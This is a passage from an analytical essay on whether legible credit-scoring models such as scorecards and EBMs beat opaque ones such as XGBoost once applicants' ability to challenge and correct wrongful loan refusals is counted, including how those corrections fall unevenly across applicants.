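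With Zhao and Cochran's figures, the test is less demanding. At a cautious lender, the scorecards wrongly refuse about 31.3 percent of applicants and XGBoost 28.8 percent. If the lender corrects 2 percent of XGBoost's mistakes, it has to correct about 10 percent of the scorecards' mistakes to do as well with them. If an EBM reduced the difference to 0.3 points, the lender would have to correct only about 3 percent of the EBM's mistakes. The choice of readable model can therefore matter more than a year or two of progress in opaque ones.

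The opaque model's correction rate can also change. A right to see one's data and have the model rerun would raise it without making the model legible. If it rose from 2 to 10 percent in the first example, the lender would have to correct 20 percent of the legible model's mistakes instead of 13. Nobody seems to have measured how many more mistakes a legibility rule would correct when people can already see and correct their data, and the test depends heavily on that difference.

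The test also leaves out loans that go bad, and challenges that succeed even though the original refusal was right. It counts a corrected refusal as no refusal, but if the bank takes four months to admit its mistake, Aisha may have lost the house.

The test's other omissions make legibility look worse than it is. If a nurse shows that a bank's rule against her profession is unjustified and the bank drops it, every nurse who applies later benefits, but the test counts only one correction. It also leaves out refusals that never happen because the lender expects someone to read the rule. A bank is unlikely to publish a scorecard that deducts points for an applicant's religion. A rule that anyone can inspect should deter discrimination more than a two-line notice does.

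The averages also don't show how the mistakes are distributed among applicants. Suppose half of the applicants in the first example have the time and confidence to challenge a refusal, and the lender corrects 25 percent of the mistakes about them but only 5 percent of the mistakes about everyone else. The average correction rate is still 15 percent, so the legible model still leaves fewer applicants wrongly refused overall. But in the other half it leaves 8.55 percent wrongly refused, compared with 7.84 percent under the opaque model. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, most of the extra refusals under the traditional scorecards were of people with recent debt problems. If those people are also less likely to challenge a refusal, legibility would help applicants like Aisha while leaving more people with recent debt problems wrongly refused.
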